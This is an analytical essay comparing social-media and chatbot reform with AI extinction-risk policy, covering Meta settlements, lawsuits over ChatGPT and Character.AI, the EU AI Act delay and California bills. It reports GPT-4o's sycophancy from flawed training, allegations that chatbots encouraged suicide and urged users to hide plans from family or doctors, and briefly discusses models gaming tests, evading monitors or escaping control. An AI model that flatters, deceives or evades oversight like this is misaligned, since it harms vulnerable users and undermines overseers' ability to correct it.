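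Meta can afford these payments. The settlement averages $1.8 billion a year, less than 1% of its 2025 revenue. WLRN's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026) reports an annual profit of $60 billion, and the two New Mexico awards together equal about six days of it. In October, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay far more, $25 billion, in a case about data privacy and hate speech. The company planned to appeal, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). By the end of that month, it had also settled with both teenagers in the second Los Angeles trial, leaving Snap as the only defendant.

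In his March interview, Harris joked that the center could close because a trillion-dollar lawsuit had fixed social media. The states' settlement is worth less than 2% of that amount. Still, reformers persuaded a jury to treat an app's design as a cause of injury, and they won changes that Meta had not made on its own. Nobody yet knows whether those changes will make teenagers healthier, because most have not taken effect. The features reformers first complained about largely remain.

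### Could advanced AI wait 13 years?

Harris regards this history as encouraging. In the Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *Here's Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future*, he recalls telling Raskin in 2013 that social media would need a trial like those against the tobacco companies. He says "it took 13 years" for the impossible to happen. He tells listeners who think AI can't be changed to remember how hopeless that earlier fight looked.

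But it took 13 years to get from the idea of a trial to a first verdict, not to safe products. One plaintiff in the second Los Angeles trial, who says she started using YouTube at three, is now 18, so nearly her whole childhood passed before that verdict.

If AI rules also take 13 years and work on them starts in 2026, they would arrive in 2039. The British code took about three years from the law to compliance, so a similar process would finish in 2029. The table shows the chance that machines able to outperform people at every task will arrive before the rules, using the timelines and constant yearly chance from the earlier example about delay.

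| Year with a 50% chance of arrival | Machines arrive before a 3-year reform | Machines arrive before a 13-year reform |
|---|---|---|
| About 2029 | 50% | 95% |
| 2042 | 12% | 43% |
| 2098 | 3% | 12% |

On the AI Impacts median timeline of 2042, a reform as slow as the social media trials has a slightly better than even chance of arriving in time, and those are poor odds if the danger is extinction. The table overstates the consequences of being late, because such machines might not cause disaster and partial rules could help before 2039. But it also leaves out the possibility that a less capable system does terrible harm sooner.

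AI reform may also go faster than social media reform did. Camille Carlton, the center's policy director, argues that people have recognized the harms of AI much more quickly. Families began suing chatbot companies within two years of ChatGPT's release, and their lawyers could borrow arguments from the social media cases. But even quick lawsuits are poorly suited to extinction risk, because a court usually needs an injured person and a record of what went wrong, and neither would exist after an extinction. The British example is more relevant to advanced AI because a regulator set requirements for a whole class of products in advance, without having to prove harm to one user at a time.

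### The AI Roadmap

The Center for Humane Technology's current program is a 2026 report with seven principles. The center's page *The AI Roadmap* gives a reason for each principle, and the table summarizes these reasons.

| Principle | The problem as the center sees it |
|---|---|
| Build AI safely and transparently | Companies cut corners on testing and discourage staff from speaking up |
| Give companies a duty of care to the public | They face few consequences for harm they could have foreseen |
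| Center design on human well-being | Chatbots imitate intimacy so that people keep talking |
| Don't automate away meaningful work | Companies treat mass job loss as an inevitable side effect |
| Protect rights and freedom | Companies take people's data and work, and AI makes surveillance and fraud easier |
| Agree on international limits | Countries and companies are racing towards AI that could escape human control |
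| Balance power over AI | A few firms and individuals make decisions for everyone |

The center wants to pursue each principle through social norms, laws and product design at once. Pete Furlong, its senior policy analyst, illustrates this with liability. The norm is that AI is a product whose maker is responsible for its safety. A bill by Senators Durbin and Hawley would write this into law. Companies would then have a financial reason to design safer products, much as carmakers install seatbelts. Furlong expects new norms to create demand for laws, laws to change designs, and better designs to change in turn what people consider normal.

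The sequence is plausible, and parts of it happened with social media. The idea that apps could addict children spread for years before juries acted on it. But norms changed long before the law did, and the law still hasn't changed endless scrolling. Companies can also fight at each stage. Furlong says AI companies have argued in court and in lobbying that a chatbot's output is speech, not a product, and free-speech law was one of the obstacles that stopped the New Mexico judge.

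Most of the seven principles concern everyday reform. Only the sixth deals mainly with loss of control, though independent testing under the first could serve both agendas. When asked in the episode which single change should come first, Furlong chose clear accountability for companies and Carlton chose rights and protections for people. Neither chose international limits. Their answers suggest that the group puts everyday reform first, even though its co-founder compares the callers of 2023 to the scientists who built the atomic bomb. But the answers may only reflect what a small policy team thinks it can win.

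### Snowballs and second attempts

Carlton compares small wins to snowballs that can become an avalanche. Harris lists some wins so far: age checks on Apple devices, laws on sexually explicit deepfakes in 45 states, and bills in nine states to deny AI legal personhood. Some of these have little direct connection with a catastrophe; deepfake laws, for example, don't make a future AI system easier to switch off.

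Small wins could still help indirectly by creating institutions. TechCrunch's *A roadmap for AI, if anyone will listen* reports that Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, sees child safety as the most promising way to get a requirement for testing before release, which lawmakers could later extend to larger dangers. An agency that can already keep an unsafe companion chatbot off the market would need new tests to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon, but it wouldn't have to argue again that AI should be tested before release. It is uncertain whether lawmakers would extend the requirement, and they might decide that AI needed no further regulation once children were safe.

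The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has warned about superhuman AI for many years. Its 2025 paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt dangerous advances while preserving access to current, safe AI. Members would cap the size of training runs and track AI chips to check that everyone complied. MIRI thinks that less demanding plans probably wouldn't work, and that governments should design the halt to last for decades if necessary.

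The objection behind such proposals is that a permanent loss of control over AI would leave no chance to correct the mistake, whereas Meta could hurt a generation of teenagers, lose in court and then change Instagram. Harris's own argument about cures and rogue AI supports this, because if a great benefit can't offset a loss of control, a long record of successful lawsuits can't either.

This is a strong reason to think small reforms aren't enough, but it doesn't make them useless. An agreement between rival powers needs governments willing to restrain profitable companies, and a government that can't make an app turn off autoplay is unlikely to have that will. Small wins could help build it, but they would have to do so fairly soon, because MIRI also expects AI hardware to spread and the bottlenecks in its supply chain to loosen, which would make a halt harder to enforce. Someone who thinks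 the danger is five years away should therefore put the treaty first and treat any gains from small reforms as a bonus. If the danger is several decades away, it makes more sense to build public support and regulators' skills first.

### What the group gave up

The Center for Humane Technology describes a milder change than Harris's "full pivot". *The CHT Perspective* says the center "expanded its focus" and remains committed to changing harmful social media design. The center's *Press & Media* page, which lists appearances from November 2021 to April 2024, provides a rough check. Only two of the 30 entries before 10 March 2023 have titles that mention AI or chatbots. For the next six months, nearly all the titles that name a subject concern AI.

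The balance changed again from October 2023. Of the 24 entries since then, ten concern social media, attention or children's safety online, ten concern AI, and four have titles too vague to classify. Six of the ten on social media and children mention Carlton, and none mentions Harris. Harris, the group's best-known spokesman, seems to have moved to AI while the policy staff kept working on both. Titles are a crude guide because journalists choose what to ask about, and the list doesn't show budgets or working hours.

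Harris evidently turned much of his attention away from social media, but it is harder to show that the cause suffered. A large group of states sued Meta in October 2023, seven months after he began warning publicly about AI, and the verdicts and the settlement followed while he was still mostly talking about AI. Those cases relied on lawyers, parents, state officials and former employees. If Harris had campaigned with them full time, they might have won more, perhaps including a federal law that covered every platform. But nothing in the court cases suggests that his absence held them back.

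The move also changed which technology the group works on more than it changed the group's agenda. The Center for Humane Technology's *Preserving What Makes Us Human*, another of its AI reports, examines how AI affects human development and the most intimate parts of people's lives. The center has also supported families who sued over chatbots. Much of its AI work is therefore reform of everyday technology, aimed at companion chatbots as well as feeds. If anything now gets less of its attention, it is probably the older products that teenagers still use every day.

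## Chatbots that harmed their users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the new version flattered people, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers use the word sycophancy for a chatbot's tendency to please users at the expense of honesty. The problem is relevant to both reformers, who can treat it as a defect in a consumer product, and alignment researchers, who can treat it as a case of training that produced something the developers didn't intend. If the same remedies served both agendas, funders and regulators would have less need to choose between them.

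### How user approval can produce flattery

A developer first trains a language model on a large body of text and then on examples of good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces answers to a prompt, the developer scores them, and the training process makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines signals such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, but none of them directly measures what is good for the person asking.

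The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to like agreement. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. The company believes that together they weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

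In an invented example, someone asks a chatbot whether to quit a job to sell a product that nobody has bought yet. An honest answer gets 8 points from the main signal and 4 from user approval. A flattering answer gets 5 and 9. Which answer scores higher overall depends on how much weight user approval carries.

| Weight of user approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.2 | 5.8 |
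| 37.5% | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 7.0 |

Once approval counts for more than 37.5%, training favors flattery, even though nobody asked for it and the main signal still prefers honesty.

OpenAI's checks missed the problem. The update did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, as one would expect if its fault was pleasing them too much. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It later described that decision as "the wrong call". This is OpenAI's own account, and outsiders can't rerun the training to check it.

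### What the families allege and what courts have decided

The withdrawn update can't have caused the two best-known deaths. Sewell Setzer, who was 14, died in February 2024 after using another company's chatbots. Adam Raine, who was 16 and used ChatGPT, died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update. But OpenAI replaced the update with an earlier version of GPT-4o, and other plaintiffs say GPT-4o was dangerous from the start. Fortune (2025) reports that seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 accuse OpenAI of releasing the model despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative.

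Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024. Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, and her son had formed a deep attachment to some of them. She alleged that the company lacked proper safeguards and didn't respond adequately when he wrote about harming himself. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed and dismissed one, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). At that stage a judge decides only whether the claims could succeed if the alleged facts were true, so the ruling did not establish that the chatbot caused his death.

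Commentators disagree about what the judge decided. One article is titled *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025), but lawyers writing for Mondaq say the ruling left open whether the chatbot was a product. The case won't resolve the question, because the defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and the plaintiffs in four other cases, as Duffy (2026) reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. They didn't disclose the terms, and the settlements still needed court approval at the time.

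Raine's parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal plans, gave him instructions and discouraged him from letting his family find out. In their complaint, they also allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, according to Orlins in *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, a newsletter that strongly supports the family.

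OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, reports that the company argues he broke its terms of service and claims he told the chatbot that he first had suicidal thoughts at 11. OpenAI also says ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times. Both sides' figures could be right, since a chatbot can keep recommending a helpline while making a person's situation worse. The chat logs are sealed, so outsiders can't judge.

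A San Francisco Superior Court judge's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped the Raine case with 11 others against OpenAI in February, over the family's objection, and paused all 12 until another judge took charge. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that there were 33 coordinated lawsuits by 1 December and that the parties were still disputing whether ChatGPT is legally a product. The Raine family's allegations remain unproven.

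Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October, and many of their claims resemble those that Meta had recently settled (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

### How many users show signs of crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a typical week about 0.15% of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million weekly users, that would be about 1.2 million people. About 0.07%, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, although the two groups may overlap. The company warned that such conversations are hard to detect and that its figures could change.

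These numbers don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Any product with 800 million users will have many who are in despair, and some of them may find ChatGPT helpful. To measure the harm, researchers would have to compare these users with similar people who didn't use a chatbot, or who used one with a different design.

The estimates help explain why an ordinary product trial could miss the danger. In a trial with 10,000 users, only about 15 would show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. If the new version were much worse for those 15 but slightly more pleasant for everyone else, the average rating would go up.

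### The same fault in a more capable system

Alignment researchers call the mistake in GPT-4o's training "reward misspecification". The training rewarded a substitute for what people wanted, as a feed does when it is optimized for minutes watched. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that researchers cite such mistakes as evidence that more capable systems could acquire dangerous goals. The mistake led GPT-4o to flatter its users, but a similar one in a more capable system could do more damage and be harder to correct.

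GPT-4o is a better example than social media feeds of a system doing something its owner did not want. The feeds' owners wanted people to spend more time in their apps, whereas OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy and training produced it anyway. This distinction depends on believing that OpenAI meant what it published. The plaintiffs' lawyers allege that the company designed features such as persistent memory, human-like mannerisms and heightened sycophancy to make users dependent. If they are right, GPT-4o, like the feeds, was doing much of what its owner wanted.

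The case also shows a problem with human feedback. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that training on it is useful because people can often recognize a good answer more easily than they can write one. That advantage disappears when the work is too hard for them to judge. A user who can't tell good advice from bad may reward whichever sounds more reassuring, and an engineer who can't follow an AI's code may approve it because it appears to work.

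Researchers can study how to supervise AI that surpasses every human expert before such AI exists. In one method, called sandwiching, a model is more capable at a task than its supervisor but less capable than a specialist. The supervisor tries to get good answers from the model, and the specialist checks them. Medical advice is a suitable subject. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports the allegation that GPT-4o drew up a schedule for a 31-year-old woman to stop taking her seizure medicine and urged her to hide it from her doctors. She died in February 2026. Her neurologist said that, given her history, he wouldn't have considered reducing the drug. Whatever a court decides, a method that lets ordinary users get advice a neurologist would accept could also help engineers supervise systems more capable than they are.

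### Where the comparison breaks down

OpenAI noticed the April fault within days. It changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Like a social media feed, the model did nothing to prevent these changes, so the episode is very weak evidence about loss of control. If anything, a sycophantic model complies too much with the user.

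Chatbot harms are also visible, though not always in time for anyone to intervene. Many people noticed the update's flattery at once, but a dangerous conversation with one teenager can stay private for months. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that the parents of Mathias, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, say he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before he died and that nobody alerted them.

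Courts can award compensation for a death, which helps a family with its losses and may change what a company does next. The harm to the person who died is as permanent as any catastrophe, but society can still protect other people.

### Age checks and crisis referral

In autumn 2025, Character.AI stopped letting people under 18 have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Age limits can keep children away from products designed for adults if the checks work. But lawyers sued OpenAI that November on behalf of seven people, six of whom were adults. Habib's parents also say that ChatGPT continued to present suicide in a harmful way even though it had information that he was 15, so a company has to act on a user's age once it knows it.

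Age checks would do almost nothing about a system that escapes human control, because the danger wouldn't depend on who was using it. Similar identity checks could help prevent misuse, though, for example by limiting access to tools for cyberattacks.

California's companion-chatbot law requires companies to have a procedure for crisis referral, which directs someone who writes about suicide to a helpline or a trained person. If OpenAI is right that its chatbot made more than 100 referrals in the Raine case, repeating a phone number isn't enough. A better procedure might end the conversation or offer to connect the user with a person immediately.

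The monitoring behind a helpline message could be useful against an uncontrolled AI, although the message itself wouldn't restrain one either. Software that scans conversations for signs of suicide is similar in principle to software that scans an AI agent's actions for attempts to disable its own safeguards. Both need somebody responsible for acting on the alarm. The Raines allege that hundreds of alarms led to no effective response, and monitoring AI agents would give no protection if the company treated warnings about them the same way. To guard against loss of control, the monitor would also have to work without the AI's cooperation.

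### Product liability

The families mostly rely on ordinary injury law. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer can owe damages for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The Raines argue that ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). OpenAI argues in San Francisco that ChatGPT is a service, so these stricter rules wouldn't apply. The company has also told a federal court in Florida that ChatGPT isn't a product, in lawsuits over a 2025 university shooting, according to Field's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (2026).

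Liability can make safer design cheaper than carelessness, but a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing $100 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $10 billion. A purely self-interested company would therefore spend no more than $10 billion to prevent the disaster.

This limit already matters for smaller harms. Investors valued Character.AI at more than $1 billion in 2023, but *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the company sought bankruptcy protection in October 2026 and is looking for a buyer. People with claims against a bankrupt company usually have to share whatever is left. Garcia's case also named Google, which could afford to pay, but a family suing a small company on its own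 might win and recover little.

Lawsuits can still help the existential-risk agenda. Plaintiffs can demand internal documents, and the lawyers in the coordinated cases expect to review terabytes of data. If those records show that managers overruled safety staff, legislators will know more about how the company might behave when the stakes are higher. But the evidence would arrive years after the decision, and a settlement may keep it secret.

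### Incident reporting

Eight months before the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, OpenAI's software flagged the alleged shooter's account for planning gun violence. The company closed the account but didn't tell the police, and she opened another. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that investigators had recommended referring the case to the police, but the company's public-relations officials overruled them. OpenAI denies that those officials were involved.

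Requiring companies to report dangerous users might prevent some attacks, but false alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose 1,000 of 800 million users are planning an attack, and the detection software catches them all while wrongly flagging only one person in 10,000. It would still flag about 80,000 innocent people, or 80 for every real attacker. Human reviewers could reduce that number, but they would have to read many private conversations. Neither reporting nor review would help control an AI that acted on its own.

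Reports about failures of the AI itself are more useful to both agendas. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) proposes a confidential database of near misses, like aviation's, with shared categories for their causes. OpenAI's explanation of the April update is a good example of what such a report could contain, because other developers could learn from it that individually harmless changes to training can cause problems when combined. OpenAI chose what to publish, but a reporting law could require the same explanation from a company that would prefer to say nothing.

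A database like this would be valuable for addressing loss of control if smaller failures come first, such as an AI agent that gets around a restriction and is caught. It would be much less valuable if the first serious failure were too severe to recover from, or if a system hid its earlier attempts.

### Testing before release

OpenAI promised in May 2025 to add tests for sycophancy, to let problems with a model's behavior block a launch, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. Habib's parents want a stricter rule. Families usually have to prove harm after a company releases a product, but this rule would limit children's access to ChatGPT until someone independent has verified that it is safe.

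OpenAI's earlier testing procedure gives the distraction claim some support. The company says it tested extensively for whether its most advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but had no comparable tests for sycophancy. The tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Critics could reasonably say that OpenAI had formal protections against catastrophic risks but not everyday ones. But the company's account doesn't show that testing for weapons risks took staff away from work on sycophancy. OpenAI already had researchers studying emotional reliance, and says it hadn't made personal advice a primary focus because it had seen less of that use a year earlier.

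Lawmakers could extend a testing requirement from chatbots to larger dangers, as Tegmark hopes, so this remedy offers the existential-risk side more than most of the others do. However, the tests for those dangers would have to happen earlier. A check just before release is early enough for a chatbot, which can't mislead the public until the public can use it, but it would be too late if a dangerous system escaped while its developer was still training it or using it privately.

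The tests would also have to be harder to fool. Someone who looks for the right signs can detect sycophancy in a model's ordinary conversations, but a system that could recognize a test might behave well only during the test. Some researchers therefore want to inspect a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

### Changes to training

OpenAI also said it would change its training and instructions to make its models less sycophantic, and it removed GPT-4o from the consumer app in February 2026. Retraining may help. In October 2025 the company reported that an updated GPT-5 gave acceptable replies in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI ran these tests itself and scored them automatically, and nearly one reply in ten still fell short of its standard.

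Such changes are more likely to help with loss of control if they are general. A penalty for flattery would make chatbots safer but wouldn't help developers find the next mistake in the reward. The same is true of a firm rule against advice on prescription drugs, which the parents of the woman with epilepsy say OpenAI should have had. A method for detecting when people approve answers they would reject if they knew more would be useful far beyond chatbots, because supervisors of more capable systems will face this problem more often.

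Kasirzadeh answers the objection that present-day fixes can't scale to superintelligence by comparing them to aircraft inspections, which began simply and developed into today's strict standards through decades of learning from failures. Her comparison supports starting with the chatbots people already use. But engineers could keep learning for decades because each crash left other people alive to investigate it and improve other aircraft. Developers who want the same chance with AI need to learn as much as they can from systems like GPT-4o, which they can still switch off.

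## Legislatures that took up both agendas

Several remedies for chatbot harm, such as testing before release and incident reporting, need a law. A parliament sits for a limited number of days, and few of its members and staff know enough about AI to write rules for it. If one agenda crowds out the other, a legislature is a likely place for it to happen. The European Union and California worked on both agendas between 2023 and 2026, and each passed some rules while others failed or were delayed.

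### Two sets of duties in one European law

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, imposes two sets of duties. The first depends on what people use a system for. If an employer uses AI to sort job applications, or a bank uses it to judge whether someone can repay a loan, the Act classifies the system as high-risk. Its provider must check the training data for bias, keep technical records, and design the system so that a person can oversee it. Similar duties cover AI that performs a safety function in products such as lifts and toys.

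The other set of duties applies to a model regardless of how people use it. Developers of general-purpose models, which can handle many kinds of task, must document them. The Act adds stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must test such a model for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The code of practice for these developers lists four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Most of that list comes from the existential-risk agenda, although reformers of everyday technology have also long complained about manipulation.

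The Commission's 2021 proposal dealt almost entirely with uses of AI. Lawmakers added duties for models in 2023, after ChatGPT's success. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for models until shortly before the final deal. The dispute took up negotiating time, but the duties for high-risk uses remained in the final deal.

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the model duties with fines. Most of the high-risk duties were due to start the same day, but a new law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had postponed them. Duties for uses such as hiring and credit now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months late, and duties for AI in products start on 2 August 2028, a year late. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a law firm's summary, confirms that the Omnibus did not defer the model duties. Someone who believes that extinction warnings displace everyday reform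 would expect this pattern, with Europe's rules on extreme risk on schedule and its rules on biased hiring software delayed.

### Why the hiring rules slipped

The official reasons are more mundane. According to the opening recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Omnibus, the technical standards were late, national governments were slow to set up enforcement authorities, and starting on time would have raised costs too much. The standards matter because a company that follows an approved one can presume that it complies with the law. Without one, a firm that sells hiring software knows that it must look for bias in its data but not how thorough the search has to be.

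The wider motive was economic. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) lists strengthening competitiveness and reducing the burden on business among its aims. Niestadt's briefing for the European Parliament, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), connects these aims to the Draghi report, which blamed heavy regulation for some of Europe's economic weakness. The briefing also gives the Commission's estimate that postponing the high-risk duties would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million.

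Industry had asked for the delay. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, called it necessary, and telecommunications companies wanted a longer one. DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association, argues in *AI omnibus* (2026) that settling the dates would remove "artificial time pressure" and let lawmakers consider further changes to the Act. Cyprus Mail's *EU to delay high risk AI rules until 2027 after Big Tech pushback* (2025) reports that the US government had also opposed Europe's technology rules. The consumer organisation BEUC and the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory objected to the delay. According to Niestadt, small firms that answered the Commission's consultation mostly wanted guidance and support rather than changes to the law.

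The Commission didn't carry out an impact assessment because, it said, its amendments were "technical in nature". It therefore estimated what companies would save by waiting but not what other people would lose, though a delay can do a lot of damage even if the rules stay the same. If being wrongly rejected by hiring software costs someone €5,000 in pay, the savings would equal the pay lost through between 13,600 and 40,800 wrongful rejections, across a union of about 450 million people. Nobody knows whether the postponed duties would have prevented that many, and they might have prevented few if companies didn't know how to comply.

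Some of the loss will also last longer than 16 months. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their makers significantly change the design, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in autumn 2027 can therefore keep selling that version after the duties begin without meeting them. Under the original timetable, the tool would have had to comply from its first day on sale.

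### Whether extreme risk played a part

Neither the recitals nor the explanatory part of the Commission's proposal gives extreme or systemic risk as a reason for the delay. Official documents can omit embarrassing reasons, but the stated ones fit the Commission's wider effort to simplify EU law. By the time ministers adopted the Omnibus, the Commission had proposed ten simplification packages, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice on the website of the EU's diplomatic service. They covered subjects such as farming, chemicals, cars and food safety, where fear of superintelligence is an unlikely motive.

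Colorado is a rough comparison. In 2024 it passed a law against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, but the law had no equivalent of Europe's rules for the most powerful models. Companies complained about the cost, and in August 2025 the state postponed the law from February to June 2026. One state is a small sample, but Colorado shows that such rules can be delayed even when they aren't competing with rules on extreme risk.

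Some Commission officials may still have worked on the code of practice for general-purpose models when they could have been working on guidance for high-risk systems. The Commission helped produce the code in time for the duties on those models to begin in August 2025, but the guidance was still unfinished that November, when the Commission proposed the delay. However, the Act itself set the earlier deadline for models, and a shortage of Commission staff can explain only the late guidance. The rest of the holdup came from Europe's standards bodies, which were writing the standards, and national governments, which had to choose their own enforcers.

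Competition for staff could now become more serious. The Omnibus makes the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The office also supervises AI within very large platforms and search engines. It therefore must monitor both the most capable models and many of the chatbots and other products built on them. The Commission estimated that the new work would require 53 full-time staff and that it could move 15 of them from other jobs. If the EU's budget doesn't pay for the other 38, managers will have to decide whether their engineers should examine a companion chatbot or test a model for weapons risks.

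The same arrangement could also help both agendas. The AI Office can enter a company's premises, copy its records and order it to provide access to an AI system. An inspector who learns how a model works while investigating one danger will be better prepared to investigate another. This benefit depends largely on whether the office gets enough money, and the Omnibus only tells the Commission to provide "adequate" resources within the normal budget process.

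### An everyday ban in under nine months

The law that postponed the duties on hiring software also added a ban. From 2 December 2026, nobody may offer an AI system in the EU for making realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without that person's consent, or for making child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it and the provider hasn't taken reasonable precautions. Using an AI system at work to make this material is also illegal.

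The Commission hadn't proposed this ban. National governments added it to their negotiating position in March 2026, and Parliament's committees supported a similar one days later. The two sides reached a deal in May after nine hours of talks. Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* links the ban to the scandal over Grok, a chatbot on the social network X that had produced sexualized pictures of real people. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* mentions investigations into such images by the Commission and by British and Irish regulators.

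Less than nine months passed between the governments' position and the starting date. Lawmakers evidently could act on an everyday harm while the Commission was preparing to police the most powerful models. It helped that there was a public scandal and that almost no respectable company would defend the product. Hiring software, by contrast, has many respectable customers, and the people it rejects may never find out why.

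The ban also makes the official case for delay look a little selective. Providers of image generators must judge which precautions are "reasonable and adequate", with a list of examples but no technical standard to guide them. Lawmakers considered similar uncertainty a good reason to delay the duties on makers of hiring software. The cases differ, because a ban on one type of output is simpler than a long list of duties, but lawmakers were clearly more willing to impose uncertainty where the harm was notorious.

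Several of the precautions on the list, including training a model to refuse requests and filtering its outputs, can also stop it from helping with weapons. Improving them for one purpose may help with the other.

Everyday reformers also won some smaller arguments. The Commission wanted companies to no longer have to register AI systems that they had themselves exempted from the high-risk category, but Parliament and the national governments kept a simplified form of registration. The Omnibus also lets more companies use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias, if no other data would work and they delete it afterwards. European data-protection authorities had asked for strict limits on this permission, because a measure against discrimination can put privacy at risk. Everyday reformers therefore face trade-offs among their own goals, even when existential risk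 isn't involved.

### California's 2024 session

California mostly handles the two agendas in separate bills, so it is easier to see which bills failed. Its governor, Gavin Newsom, can also veto bills, and he normally explains his vetoes.

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 was the most ambitious bill on extreme risk. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a written safety plan, a way to shut the model down and a yearly outside audit. The state could have sued them if a model caused a disaster. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, and Hinton and Bengio supported it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. After winning amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

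Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it ignored smaller models and, as Swoboda and colleagues report, also worried that it would burden the state's AI companies and hinder innovation. Over the previous month he had signed 17 other bills on generative AI. They included bills to outlaw sexual deepfakes, protect actors against digital copies of themselves, and require developers to describe their training data. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, campaigned for its members' protection and also supported SB 1047.

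Swoboda and colleagues cite the veto and the deepfake laws against the distraction claim, but they leave out AB 2930, a failed bill on everyday technology by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would have required companies to check automated decision tools for discrimination and to tell people when using one. The bill died without a final vote at the end of August, the same week the legislature passed SB 1047.

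AB 2930 looks more like a case of displacement than any other California bill. The legislature's few AI specialists had to deal with both it and SB 1047 in the last days of the session, and SB 1047 got far more publicity. But businesses had fought AB 2930 hard, and late amendments had already narrowed it to employment. Without SB 1047, AB 2930's supporters might have had more time to negotiate, but they would have faced the same opponents.

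If anything, the veto better fits the claim that everyday concerns distract from existential risk. Newsom complained that SB 1047 didn't consider whether a model was used for important decisions or with sensitive data, which are concerns of everyday reformers. The 17 laws also let him reject the bill and still claim to be leading the country on AI. This evidence is only suggestive, because a governor who disliked the bill's cost could have given another respectable reason for vetoing it. In 2025 he signed a different bill on the most powerful models, although it also left out smaller ones.

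### Two laws and two vetoes in 2025

That law was SB 53, also by Wiener. It makes major AI companies disclose their safety protocols (Nolan, 2025, *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*). Companies and members of the public can report serious incidents to the state's emergency office (Office of the Governor of California, 2025), and the law protects employees who reveal major dangers. The state's attorney general can seek penalties from companies that don't comply. The law has no equivalent of SB 1047's yearly audits or shutdown requirement. Anthropic endorsed it, while trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it.

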